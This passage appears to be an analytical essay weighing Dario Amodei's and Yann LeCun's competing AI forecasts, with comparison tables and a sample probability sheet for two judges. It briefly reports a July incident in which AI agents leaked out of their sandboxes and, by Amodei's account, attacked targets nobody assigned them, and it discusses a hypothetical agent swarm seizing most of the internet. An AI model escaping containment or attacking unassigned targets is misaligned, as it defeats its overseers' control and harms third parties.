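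LeCun can also be frank about the limits of his knowledge. When Amodei predicted heavy losses of entry-level jobs within one to five years, LeCun told people to listen to labour economists rather than Amodei, Altman, Bengio, Hinton "or me", according to the Financial Express article *AI Guru Yann LeCun calls Anthropic’s Dario Amodei ‘deluded’*. By the same rule, security specialists should judge what a swarm of agents could do to the internet.

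The exchange that followed was mostly about motives. In an interview with Forlini (2026), *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, LeCun called Amodei "deluded" and described warnings that AI could kill everyone as the worst marketing campaign imaginable. In November he accused Amodei of exaggerating the dangers for years so that governments would ban open models and leave Amodei in control. Faisal (2026) adds in *Yann LeCun Calls Anthropic's Dario Amodei a 'Medieval Obscurantist' in Open-Weights Feud* that Anthropic denies ever seeking a ban.

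These accusations don't fit together easily, because calling a man deluded implies that he believes his own warnings, which a schemer needn't do. Amodei might have talked himself into a belief that suits him, but LeCun's only evidence for that is Amodei's interests and friendships, and someone could make the same case against LeCun.

One part of the exchange is a factual dispute over whether the agents in the July incident did what they were asked to do. LeCun told Forlini that they were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and that the sandboxes meant to contain them leaked. Amodei holds that they attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. Bad sandboxes explain how the agents got out, but not why they attacked another company. Records of the agents' instructions could settle the dispute, whatever either man's motives are.

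### The two statements side by side

The restatements in the table add details that neither man supplied, so either could object to them. The deadline for LeCun's broader claim comes from his separate remark about the next three years.

| Step | Amodei | LeCun |
|---|---|---|
| Claim that can fail | Unless companies slow down, independent testers will find by 12 September 2027 that a swarm of AI agents can seize and hold most of a realistic copy of the internet. | By 16 September 2029, no system that gets most of its abilities from a language model will match skilled people in nine of ten chosen fields, two of them physical. |
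| Probability | none given; "could" may mean anything | none given; the flat wording suggests at least 90% |
| Evidence | good for faster progress, thin for the botnet and its date | a plausible argument about text, and one study of his own |
| Interests | Anthropic's share price and possible rules that burden rivals; the delays cost it time | a billion-dollar company built on the rival approach |
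| Background | sees unreleased models; not a security specialist | pioneer of deep learning; outside the companies with the strongest language models |
| Record | right direction, dates too early | right about neural networks, too pessimistic about language models |
| Still unknown | how well defenders would cope; what Anthropic's unpublished evidence shows | where a language model ends; whether world models keep their advantage as they grow |
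| What would count against it by December 2028 | Companies don't slow down, yet by the deadline agents still fail against ordinary defences. | A robot run mainly by a language model learns unfamiliar household and workshop jobs as fast as a person does. |
| Provisional judgement | Believe the speed-up. Treat the botnet as a danger worth testing for, not as an expected event. | The three-year claim is reasonable. The claim about the path goes well beyond the evidence. |

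Amodei and LeCun are both campaigning in essays and talks of this kind, since Amodei wants a law and LeCun wants money and talent to move to another design. But each also makes a forecast that a reader can test separately.

The two claims can also both be true. According to Alliancy, LeCun thinks only an AI superior to humans could cause the dangers that Amodei describes. But a botnet only has to break into computers faster than people can repair them, which doesn't require understanding the physical world or matching people in nine fields out of ten. Language models might become very good at breaking into computers without ever reaching human-level intelligence. A reader who accepts LeCun's view of language models therefore has no reason yet to dismiss Amodei's warning, and evidence that the warning was right would not refute that view.

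### Where careful judges could differ

Two people could apply the same steps honestly and reach different verdicts. One might give Amodei extra credit for seeing unpublished evidence, while the other gives him none because outsiders can't check it. They might disagree about whether a system trained on text, video and robot movements is still a language model. One might also read "could" as a 10% chance and the other as an even chance.

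They can record this usefully if each writes down a probability for every step before they talk. Here is an invented example for Amodei's claim about the botnet, assuming companies don't slow down.

| Step, by September 2027 | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| AI keeps improving at the recent faster pace | 70% | 60% |
| If so, a swarm becomes able to take over most of the internet | 50% | 15% |
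| If so, independent testers manage to show it | 60% | 50% |
| All three | 21% | 4.5% |

The judges nearly agree about the pace of AI, the question people argue about most. If Judge B changed only the estimate for the second step, from 15% to Judge A's 50%, B's total would rise from 4.5% to 15%, so that step accounts for most of the gap. They should therefore ask security specialists how agents perform against defended networks instead of debating Anthropic's growth figures.

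They should also agree in advance on what would change their minds. Judge B might promise to raise their estimate for the second step from 15% to 40% if agents take over a defended test network of 10,000 machines before April 2027. Judge A might promise to lower theirs to 20% if the agents fail. Both should sign and date the sheet, with the wording of the claim and their definitions attached. If they change their minds later, they can add a new line with the date and the reason, but they should leave the original entries unaltered.
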